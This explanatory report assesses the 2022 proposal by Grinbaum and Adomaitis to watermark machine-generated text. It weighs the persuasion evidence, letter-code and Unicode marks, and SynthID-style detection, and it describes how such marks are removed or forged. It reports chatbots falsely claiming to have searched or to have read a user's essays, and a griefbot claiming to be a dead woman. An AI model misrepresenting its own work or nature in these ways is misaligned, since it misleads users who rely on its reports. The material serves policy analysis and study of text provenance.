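# Grinbaum and Adomaitis on mandatory watermarks for machine-generated text

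## What did Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue, and does the argument hold?

A text watermark is a pattern in the wording or letters of a text that lets someone establish later that a machine wrote it. The machine is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. A long text takes thousands of these choices, and the model's makers can bias some of them to create a pattern that readers will not notice and that a human writer would almost never produce by accident.

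A watermark is planted in the words themselves, so it stays with them when someone copies them. People often confuse it with other ways of identifying machine-generated text. A visible label, such as a line reading "AI-generated" above a chat window, informs the reader at once but is separate from the text. File metadata, a record of origin stored with a document, is also separate and is lost when someone pastes the words into an email. A style detector is a program that guesses from vocabulary and rhythm whether a machine wrote a passage. Its result remains a guess because there is no planted signal for it to find.

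In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis argued in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022) that machine-generated text in general ought to carry a watermark. Both worked at CEA, the French public research body for atomic and alternative energies, and the European Commission funded the work through TechEthos, a project on the ethics of new technologies. The paper is a preprint of only a few pages. Engineers had already proposed watermarks for language models, mostly to protect copyright or to catch people who copy a commercial model, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted them for a moral reason.

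On moral grounds, Grinbaum and Adomaitis want every machine-written text that is "sufficiently long" to carry a hidden sign that no human wrote it. They do not say how long is long enough, who has to add the watermark, or what should happen to a company that leaves it out. They are making an ethical claim rather than drafting a law, though Grinbaum later called for a legal obligation. They did have regulators in mind, because the European Union was then preparing to ban some manipulative uses of AI, and they asked how anyone would tell machine-made political influence from legitimate human campaigning.

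### The steps and the cases

Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not number their premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Language models are *asemantic*: they produce words without understanding what the words mean, and so cannot answer for them as a human writer can.
2. Readers nevertheless *project* onto them, which is to say that they attribute knowledge, feeling or intention to the machine because of the words it produces.
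3. Projection exposes people to manipulation, falsehood and emotional distress.
4. People must therefore keep the *human-machine distinction*, the ability to tell whether a human or a machine wrote a text.
5. Machine text now reads like human text, so a mark in the text is the minimum that preserves this ability.

Much of the argument rests on examples. One concerns Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. When a user asked about the history of Prague Castle, Gopher output a statement that it was not sure it had learned this and an offer to look it up. The user accepted, and Gopher generated a fluent answer, with a founding date and the names of two kings, without running a search. The user had taken the offer in its ordinary sense and so formed a false belief about what the program was doing.

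Another case is "Jessica", a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3 that used a dead woman's past conversations to imitate her. Her boyfriend, Joshua, asked whether it was really her. The chatbot replied that of course it was, and that she was the girl he was madly in love with, to which Joshua answered, "You died."

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also cite a medieval legend in which the prophet Jeremiah makes a golem, an artificial man, so perfect that it can talk. The golem warns him that people who meet in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the other person. When Jeremiah asks what to do, the golem advises him to unmake it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis take from this that confusion about origins could lead people to abandon the technology altogether. The legend is not evidence that this will happen, but it does describe a different kind of harm from the one in Joshua's story.

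Grinbaum and Adomaitis set four requirements for a watermark. It must be unobtrusive, so that it doesn't distract someone ordering a pizza or seeking medical advice. An attentive reader must be able to find it with little effort. It must survive deliberate attempts to edit it out. And it must be readable without a secret key, because otherwise only insiders could check for it. Many watermarking schemes use such a key, a private value that determines the hidden pattern and is needed to detect it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a letter code instead, in which certain letters recur at a fixed spacing and may spell the name of the system or its maker. But surviving edits and being readable without a key are in tension, because anyone who can find the watermark also knows what to edit out.

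### Does it help to know?

The "Jessica" case is awkward for Grinbaum and Adomaitis's argument because Joshua knew he was talking to a machine. So, presumably, did the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, a case they also cite. They concede that projection does not require the user to believe that a human is on the other end, and suggest that the user's knowledge is in effect suspended during the very short time in which an emotional response forms.

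Yet a hidden pattern of letters could not, as far as one can see, have helped Joshua. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that watermarks will not, on their own, stop chatbots from manipulating emotions or spreading fake news, but still call them "a necessary step". That position is logically consistent, but it gives watermarks a modest role. They can only show where a text came from, so they can help with manipulation only as far as knowing the origin helps. Researchers have now measured how much this knowledge helps in several studies.

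Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also did not change how accurate people judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought a machine had, and the others were unsure, so the label did give people new information.

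There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. The label used the flattering term "*expert* AI", and the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand. If the arguments were sound, it was arguably sensible for readers not to care who wrote them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found something similar with a live chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, they had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label before and during the chat. When the label also revealed that the chatbot was there to persuade, and quoted its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3. The plain AI label probably didn't help because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99%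 said so afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that this does not settle what labels do for text in a feed, where the source may be unclear. The smaller shift after fuller disclosure is a bigger problem for Grinbaum and Adomaitis, because it came from telling people the text's purpose, which a mark of origin does not reveal.

Some studies do find that labels have an effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found only limited effects beyond the one in its title. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, so labels may affect images differently from text. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label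 made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though good arguments partly made up for it. A label that makes people trust machine-generated text less does so for true text as well as false.

Knowing that a partner is an AI has somewhat more effect on attachment, weakening it without preventing it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers were prepared in advance, some by real people and some by Google's PaLM 2 model playing invented students. One part of the research, with 334 participants, varied whether the partner was labelled human or AI. People who believed the partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17 on a nine-step scale of overlapping circles.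 Those who believed it was an AI rated it at 3.72 and wrote shorter answers, but their closeness still rose by about one step over the session.

The same research may contain the best evidence for Grinbaum and Adomaitis's argument. When all participants believed they were talking to a human and the questions were personal, the machine's answers produced more closeness than real people's answers did (4.48 against 3.85), even though the model was already out of date when the results appeared.

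A watermark adds little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) remained aware that their companion was artificial and still felt real emotional depth. Users of chatbots that imitate the dead, in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), wanted comfort and a temporary break from grief, so Joshua's case is no longer isolated. How developers shape the model seems to matter more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking behaviour in the model raised every measure of attachment, including sadness when the conversation ended.

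The golem fits the evidence better than "Jessica" does here. Jeremiah knows what he has made. The stranger in the street is the one confused, because he meets the creature without having asked for it and has no way to find out what it is. A watermark could help people in the stranger's position, such as a teacher with a stack of essays or the reader of an unsigned article, but it can do very little for the person in the chat.

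### Are the models still asemantic?

In 2022 Grinbaum and Adomaitis could write, without much argument, that language models "have no understanding of the meaning of words". In 2026 that claim needs defending, and there are two disputes, one over whether the text means anything and one over whether the model understands anything.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) offers the best support for what Grinbaum and Adomaitis say about the text. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment depends on what she has in mind. If she meant the animal and it is actually a cricket bat, most people would judge that she said something false, even though a true reading was available. A language model has nothing in mind, so nothing determines what its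 "bat" refers to. Readers fill the gap by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words, much as they might read a sentence into an ant's trail in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning. It is very close to what Grinbaum and Adomaitis call projection, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it often benefits readers, who can acquire true beliefs that way.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that intentions determine what words mean, even when people use them. Take the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners hear a slip, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", although the speaker obviously must have meant Thatcher. If intention fixed the reference, listeners should be able to hear "her" as Thatcher, but they can't. They conclude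 that the rules of English fix the reference, and that the same rules apply to a chatbot's sentences, which therefore have their ordinary meanings whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

Stone and Stojnić insist that this is no compliment to chatbots, and their main example resembles the Gopher case. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. The output included assurances that it was reading every word and praise for lines that were not in her essays. ChatGPT had not opened them. Those assurances can be false only if they mean something, which is a fair point against the view that they are meaningless. But Stone and Stojnić also mention the columnist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for children's camps on two odd dates and got almost a dozen, all of them real. An offer to look something up,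 which was empty in Gopher's case, can now be kept. Guinzburg and Klein both knew that they were using a machine, but they needed to know whether it had done the work.

The evidence about the model has moved against the 2022 picture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on research into what the components of neural networks respond to. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in photographs. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge. Changing the feature changes what the model writes about, so the feature is more than a by-product. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding of concepts, of facts about the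 world, and of principles that unify many facts, and they find some evidence for each. They call the idea that models merely imitate patterns "increasingly untenable", but add that crude shortcuts still operate alongside the better mechanisms.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reach a similar view from models' behaviour. They report that GPT-3.5 passed a standard test of tracking another person's false belief, in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still often answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. Later researchers found that many such errors disappear when the prompt states that the person can see through the bag. That looks more like patchy knowledge of the physical world than an inability to represent beliefs. By 2025 language models had also reached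 gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing in them tracks what the symbols are about.

"Asemantic" is out of date as a description of what these systems can do. It is still defensible as a thesis about intention, but philosophers may well argue over that thesis for decades, which makes it a poor basis for a rule that has to work in the meantime.

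### What stands without that premise

Grinbaum and Adomaitis's more everyday examples do not depend on what the model understands. They write, for instance, that an essay from a student who used a language model is of little interest for judging the student's critical thinking. If anything, this becomes truer as models improve, since a brilliant machine-written essay reveals even less about the student than a clumsy one.

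Journalism is a harder case. Readers trust a reporter partly because the reporter can lose a job or a lawsuit over a false story. A program can't, so someone else has to answer for the text. AI systems are not legal persons in English law, so a claimant must pursue the developer, the operator or the company that deployed the system, according to New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026). On 9 June 2026 a Munich court ruled, subject to appeal, that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss a philosophical version of this idea, in which people use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that such proxies do not close the responsibility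 gap, and that either chatbots do not speak at all or we have to widen our notion of responsibility.

Whoever is right, a person who wants redress must first find out that a machine was involved, and preferably whose machine it was. A mark that spells the name of the system or its manufacturer would help with that. It would help less where an editor has checked a machine draft and published it under the newspaper's name, because the newspaper then answers for the story however it was written. The case for marking is therefore strongest where it matters who wrote the text, as with the student, or where nobody has put their name to it.

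### Would a plain label do better?

The obvious objection is that a plain label could tell people what they ought to know. Connor Wright (2022) raises it in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*. He shares Grinbaum and Adomaitis's worry about manipulation but doubts their remedy. Making someone decipher a hidden code "may prove an avoidable step", he writes, when the text could carry the words "machine-generated", similar to the self-disclosure that California's chatbot law requires.

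Wright is surely right about conversations. A customer who wonders whether they are chatting with a human should not have to count letters to find out. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would reply that labels intrude, and that someone who wants medical or legal advice should not have to read past irrelevant notices. One line above a chat window intrudes very little, but repeated reminders may be worse. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly telling isolated users that their companion is not human may deepen their distress, and that many people confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human. This is more a warning than a finding, but it is a reason to prefer a signal that people notice only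 when they look for it.

The better reply to Wright is that a label is lost when text is copied, because it is attached to the window or page. A student who pastes an essay into a document leaves the label behind without trying to, and anyone who posts machine-written comments under invented names has good reason to leave it behind. Gallegos and colleagues, in the 2025 preprint of their study, mention watermarking as a technique that may provide the persistent traceability that disclosure rules need. On that view, the label is for people in the conversation and the watermark is for anyone who comes across the text later.

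A hidden mark also helps only readers who suspect that a machine wrote the text and have the means to check. The demand for a mark without a secret key therefore matters greatly to the ethical argument, because if only the model's maker can read the mark, the public can tell human from machine text only as long as the maker is willing to answer.

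## Would the letter code they proposed work?

Grinbaum and Adomaitis rejected a fairly robust kind of watermark, from 2011 work on machine translation, because only insiders could read it. A hash function, a fixed procedure for turning text into ones and zeros, produces roughly equal numbers of each from ordinary text but noticeably more of one than the other from the marked translations. The imbalance survives small edits, but only someone with the hash function can detect it.

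Marks that anyone could read had other faults. One scheme replaced common adjectives with rare ones, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis objected that this could noticeably change the reading experience. Spelling variants, such as "colour" in place of "color", disturb readers less but disappear when a copy-editor makes the spelling consistent.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis's alternative is an *equidistant letter sequence*, a code made of letters at a fixed spacing in the text. In a text from GPT-3, for example, letters 256 places apart could spell "GPT" over and over. They thought it would be even easier to repeat a common vowel, such as an "o" every 64 characters. A reader notices nothing because the words are ordinary, but a checker who knows the spacing and the starting point can read every 256th letter to find the name. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not settle whether spaces count or how the checker finds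 the starting point.

### The Bible code

The idea came from a dispute about the Book of Genesis. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) ignored the spaces in the Hebrew text and wound it round an imaginary cylinder, so that letters far apart could lie side by side. Hidden words with related meanings, such as "hammer" and "anvil", often seemed to lie close together.

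To test whether this was chance, they took 32 famous rabbis from an encyclopedia and measured how close each rabbi's hidden names lay to the hidden dates of his birth or death. They then shuffled which dates went with which rabbis 999,999 times. On their best measure, only three of the shuffled pairings were closer than the true one. After correcting for their use of four measures, they put the probability of such a result by chance at 16 in a million. The rabbis lived long after Genesis was written, so a real effect would have been a miracle. A Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* showed no such effect.

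In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) traced the result to the choice of names. The rabbis had many nicknames, acronyms and alternative spellings, and the original list used fewer than half of them. The critics kept 83 of the listed names, dropped 20 and added 29, for reasons they considered no weaker than the original ones. With the new list, the effect vanished from Genesis and appeared in *War and Peace*, at a significance level of one in a million. When a historian who had not seen the original list drew up a new one, there was nothing unusual in Genesis.

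Grinbaum and Adomaitis know this history and call the Bible code a mirage. Yet they write in their abstract that no code of the kind they propose exists in human-written texts, and the Bible code dispute doesn't support that claim. The dispute was about whether related words lay *unusually close together*. Both sides accepted that the letter sequences turn up in any long text, and McKay and colleagues show "mail" and "bombs" crossing the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Perhaps Grinbaum and Adomaitis mean only that people do not plant such codes, but a checker who sees only the letters can't tell whether a code was planted.

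### False alarms

Human text would sometimes contain the mark by accident. A rough calculation for this report counts only letters and treats them as independent. In English about 2.0% of letters are G, 1.9% are P and 9.1% are T, so any three given positions spell "GPT" with probability 0.020 × 0.019 × 0.091, or about 3.5 in 100,000. A text of 5,000 letters, around a thousand words, has 4,488 places where a "GPT" at spacing 256 could begin. The expected number is therefore about 0.16, so about one human text in seven of this length would contain the mark.

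Requiring "GPT" twice in succession would cut the chance of an accidental match in human text to about four in a million. A longer name would also help, since "Claude" at the same spacing would turn up in about one human text in 19,000. But either option needs at least 1,281 letters, or roughly 250 words, so the code could not mark a pizza order or a short comment.

The "o" code needs less text. A text of 320 letters contains 64 possible grids of five positions, and the chance that at least one grid has an "o" in all five is about 64 × 0.075⁵, or 0.00015.

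These figures hold only if the checker has fixed the letters and the spacing beforehand. On the same assumptions, this is what happens when the search widens:

| What the checker counts as a mark | Expected number in 5,000 letters of human text |
|---|---|
| "GPT" at spacing 256 | 0.16 |
| "GPT" at any spacing up to 256 | 42 |
| Five successive "o"s at spacing 64 | 0.011 |
| Any letter five times in succession at spacing 64 | 0.24 |
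| Any letter five times in succession at any spacing up to 256 | 59 |

A suspicious teacher who could choose any spacing between letters would find "GPT" dozens of times in every essay, much as people who could choose which names to look for found seemingly miraculous patterns in Genesis. A public register could fix one code for each company, but every entry would add another chance of a false alarm.

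Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, measured the same effect with modern watermarks. Their detectors had to try six possible tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. Each test alone wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, but for most of the watermarks, nearly 6% were flagged by at least one of the six. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test, which makes detectors miss more real marks.

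### Editing and forgery

An inserted letter moves every later letter one place along, so a sequence that depends on exact spacing breaks at that point. Suppose an editor makes one insertion or deletion per 100 letters on average. Five "o"s at spacing 64 span 256 steps, and the chance that none of them contains a change is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. The double "GPT" spans 1,280 steps and would survive about three times in a million, which is no better than its chance of appearing by accident. With one change per 1,000 letters, it would still survive just 28% of the time.

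The result in Genesis was just as fragile. McKay and colleagues found that deleting ten random letters from the book's 78,064 weakened it by an average factor of 4,000, and that deleting fifty removed it completely. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rejected spelling variants because copy-editors undo them, but a copy-editor can also break the letter code by changing a single "color" to "colour" in the wrong place.

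The "o" code does better in a long text. A text of 5,000 letters has 78 marked positions, which form 74 overlapping runs of five. With one change per 100 letters, five or six of those runs would survive on average, and a program that looked for fragments could probably still find the mark. But someone could remove the mark by adding only one letter in every 256, about twenty in the whole text, which would break every run.

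Anyone can read the letter code, so anyone can imitate it. Starting from any "g" in a human text, a forger would typically need to add or cut about 25 letters to bring a "p" into place, and five or six more for the "t". Rewording a sentence or two would be enough. Someone could plant the code to get a classmate accused of cheating, or to cast doubt on a genuine leaked letter. Repeating the code makes forgery tedious by hand, but a program could do it, and the checker couldn't tell a planted "GPT" from a real one. A secret key guards against this because outsiders don't know what pattern to plant.

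### Could a model write it?

Grinbaum and Adomaitis say models programmed to use these codes "will have no trouble" producing suitable text. They report no test, and nobody appears to have published an implementation since.

The claim is less obvious than it looks, because a language model processes tokens rather than letters. Wang and Li show that "watermark" is the single number 88006 in the Qwen2.5 model's tokenizer, while other tokenizers split it into "water" and "mark" or "waterm" and "ark". The spelling can't be read from the number. Models learn some of it indirectly, according to *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), because English restricts which letters can follow one another. For example, "ck" rarely begins a word. With a common type of tokenizer, a test for letter information reached 86.2% accuracy on tokens from inside a word but only 75.3% on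 tokens that begin one. To write the letter code unaided, a model would need to know how its tokens are spelled and keep an exact count over hundreds of letters.

The closest evidence comes from easier tasks, which don't require counting letters across a paragraph. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 leading models could answer questions while favouring certain tokens, favouring words with certain first letters, or making the first letters of their sentences spell a string. No model produced both a detectable mark and good writing on all three tasks. Gemini-3-pro followed the first-letter instruction so thoroughly that a detector could perfectly separate its marked answers from unmarked text, but the perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unexpected the wording is to a language model, rose from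 4.33 to 67.61.

Training made the marks much easier to detect. Liu and colleagues had one copy of a model generate text while a program raised the probability of suitable tokens, and trained a second copy to match those probabilities from the instruction alone. They then rewarded the second copy for producing detectable marks. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the average share of marked answers detected rose from 10.0% to 97.4% for Qwen3-14B, and from 33.7% to 96.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, with little loss of quality. So the early failures probably don't reflect a permanent limit.

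The software that runs the model could also handle the letters. Wang and Li describe a toy scheme, LetterMark, in which a secret key and the last few letters of the text determine a list of favoured letters for each position. The software scores every candidate token by its share of favoured letters and makes the high scorers more likely. If "t" and "a" are favoured in their positions and "e" is not, "tea" scores two thirds. The scheme doesn't require the model to be able to spell. Because the lists depend on the preceding letters rather than on a count from the beginning, an inserted letter affects only the lists for the next few letters.

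Software could presumably enforce the equidistant code in a similar way, by counting letters and favouring tokens that put a "g" or an "o" where the code requires one. At a spacing of 256, it would have to do this only about twenty times in a thousand words. But few of the words that fit a sentence will have a "g" in the right place, so the software might have to plan ahead to avoid clumsy phrasing.

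Work on other letter constraints suggests that this is feasible. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) describes rewriting Fitzgerald's 47,094-word novel without the most common letter in English, using methods that included beam search, which keeps several possible continuations open at once. *Stylometric Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a watermark closer to the proposal, which raises the probability of tokens that form acrostics. An acrostic built on the first letters of sentences is more robust than one built on the spacing between letters, because an extra letter in the middle of a sentence leaves it intact. Grinbaum and Adomaitis were probably right that a machine can be made to write their code, but wrong that this would be easy. The more serious problems are what happens to the text afterwards and what a checker can conclude from finding the letters.

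### A mark in the spaces

A mark that needs no key avoids several of these problems. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) quotes Grinbaum and Adomaitis's call for "unintrusive, yet easily accessible marks" and proposes one that takes a few lines of code. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many kinds of blank space. The paper's simplest method replaces each ordinary space with a "three-per-em" space, which looks the same on a screen. A program checks a text by looking for that character.

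The method changes only spaces, not words, so the writing doesn't suffer. In translation tests it flagged no unmarked texts and missed only four marked ones, each a single word with no space to replace. The mark survives copying and pasting, and ordinary editing leaves most of the spaces alone. Readers can't see it, but anyone can run the check. The method is clearly better than the letter code at avoiding accidental false alarms and surviving casual editing.

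It is no better against someone determined to cheat, because one find-and-replace command restores the ordinary spaces, and retyping or printing the text also removes the mark. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025), which tested ten Unicode-based marks on six language models, warns that they may be unsuitable where the mark must go unnoticed, since an attacker could screen every text with a model. Faking the mark is even easier. Sato and colleagues themselves suggest that a human news writer could add it to an article, in which case finding it would show only that someone had used the tool.

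They reply that most students know nothing about Unicode, and that catching one student may deter the rest. They also argue that any watermark can be removed. Their theorem concerns marks that hardly change a text's meaning and detectors that never flag unmarked text. Such a detector can't flag anything the unmarked model could have written, so in principle someone can remove the mark by replacing the text with a close equivalent that the unmarked model could have produced. They suggest that translating the text into French and back comes close enough to this in practice. The theorem also covers watermarks with a secret key, but it doesn't show how hard a particular watermark would be to remove.

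## How do the text watermarks in use work, and how well?

The watermarks that companies have adopted are statistical patterns that only someone with a secret key can find, the kind that Grinbaum and Adomaitis rejected.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed such a watermark for language models in 2022 and described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. When a model has several good candidates for the next token, the software normally uses a random number to choose between them. Aaronson suggested calculating that number from a secret key and the last few tokens instead. Readers would notice no difference, but anyone with the key could redo the calculation and see that the text matched it far better than it would by chance. He preferred this to a searchable archive of everything the model had written, because searches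 could expose what other people had used it for. OpenAI built a prototype but never released it, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor, as Aaronson later wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues soon published a simpler method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which cites Grinbaum and Adomaitis among those who had argued that people must be able to detect machine-generated text. Before each new token, a program uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely. In the paper's opening example, the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, so a human writer would use about 9 green tokens in a passage of 36. The watermarked passage had 28, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion.

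Green lists push the model towards some words regardless of which it would otherwise have chosen. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", a strict ban would stop the model from writing the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore only nudge the probabilities, so that a nearly certain word is still chosen. Aaronson's method avoids the problem by leaving the probabilities alone and changing only the source of the random numbers.

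### The tournament

Google DeepMind combined elements of both methods in SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Google uses it in Gemini, and Claude's watermark is a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). For each new token, the software does the following:

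1. It combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number from which it can calculate many random-looking numbers.
2. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. It draws a set of candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
4. It pairs off the candidates. In each pair the one with the higher score advances, and a random choice settles ties. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until one token remains.

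A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. DeepMind generally used 30 rounds, which would in theory need more than a billion candidates, but software can use mathematical shortcuts to avoid this. In one test on a small model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "overcast" and "grey" the same probability of coming next. After those words, the key might give "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0 in the first round, so "grey" beats "overcast" whenever they meet in that round. After different words, the scores might be reversed. Neither word gains an advantage on average, so the watermark shouldn't make any single answer worse. It does make repeated answers to the same question somewhat more alike.

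To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate each token's score, then averages the scores. This doesn't require the model. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should have a higher average.

### Why facts and code carry so little of the mark

How much more depends on how much choice the model had. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a formula for a tournament with one round. The probability that the chosen token scores 1 is

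1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible next tokens.

C is also the probability that two draws produce the same token. If both candidates are the same token, they have the same score, so the winner has a 1/2 chance of scoring 1. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so the chance is 3/4. Weighting these two chances by C and 1 − C gives the formula.

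| The model's options for the next token | C | Probability that the chosen token scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two tokens, at 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.545 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 0.25 | 0.6875 |

When only one next token is possible, the watermark can't affect the choice, so that token scores the same as unmarked text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Much computer code is similar, since a different symbol would often break the program. Researchers call the amount of choice *entropy*, and low-entropy text has little room for a watermark.

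Detecting a watermark takes much more text when the model's choices are more predictable. By an approximation that Delbianco and colleagues use, a one-round detector that catches 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones needs about 250 tokens if every choice is between two equally likely options, but about 1,950 if every choice is split 90 to 10. More rounds provide more evidence per token, but each adds less than the one before because earlier rounds have used up some of the available choice.

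### How well it works in tests

Google tested watermarking's effect on quality with real users. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. A thumbs-up is a crude measure of quality, and Google published only the overall figures. But DeepMind published the data from a smaller test, in which human raters compared answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings also showed no significant difference.

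In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) found that the public version of SynthID-Text caused no measurable loss of quality in prose. They tested it on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it, using different random starting points for the unmarked two to show how much answers vary anyway. The watermark lowered average perplexity by 0.3% on each model, while the two unmarked sets from Llama differed by 1.5%. A language model that judged unlabelled pairs of answers chose marked and unmarked ones about equally often.

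The models also attempted 364 programming problems, ten times each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, against 63.8% of the unwatermarked ones. The loss on Llama is probably real, because the confidence interval excludes zero, so programmers have some reason to care about the watermark, although the effect is small.

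Detection worked much less well. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found 39% of marked prose texts at 200 tokens and 56 to 59% at 400. If a teacher had 100 answers of about 150 words each, and 20 of them carried the mark, the detector would find about eight of the 20 and wrongly flag about one of the other 80.

On code, the detector barely beat chance. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, it would score the watermarked one higher only 55 to 57% of the time. Between 25 and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told the two versions apart.

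Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported far better results in 2023. Their method detected 98.4% of 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. But it changes the model's probabilities, which strengthens the signal. They also tested it on an older model continuing news articles, which probably left more choice at each token. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can make them even more certain. If this trend continues, text watermarks may become harder to detect as models improve.

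The watermarks in Gemini and Claude could perform better or worse than those tested by Nemecek and colleagues, who used small models and a detector that simply averaged the scores. Google also distributes a trained detector, which may do better. Nemecek and colleagues complain mainly about this uncertainty. Users can't turn the watermark off to compare answers, and the companies haven't disclosed how strongly they apply it or whether they switch it off for predictable text. Outsiders can confirm Anthropic's assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, but they can't check most of its other assurances.

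Privacy is the hardest case to verify. The published method stores nothing about the user, and Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a person or organisation. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by seeing which key matched, and outsiders couldn't tell. Nemecek and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing this, but they want independent auditors to inspect the keys, and point out that no accredited body exists to do so. They also want companies to release matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of just yes or no. The last two requests seem modest, since a company can produce the answers by changing a setting and its detector already calculates the score.

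### What ordinary editing does

A token's score depends on the token itself and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil up to five scores. Unlike in the letter code, the replacement doesn't affect the rest.

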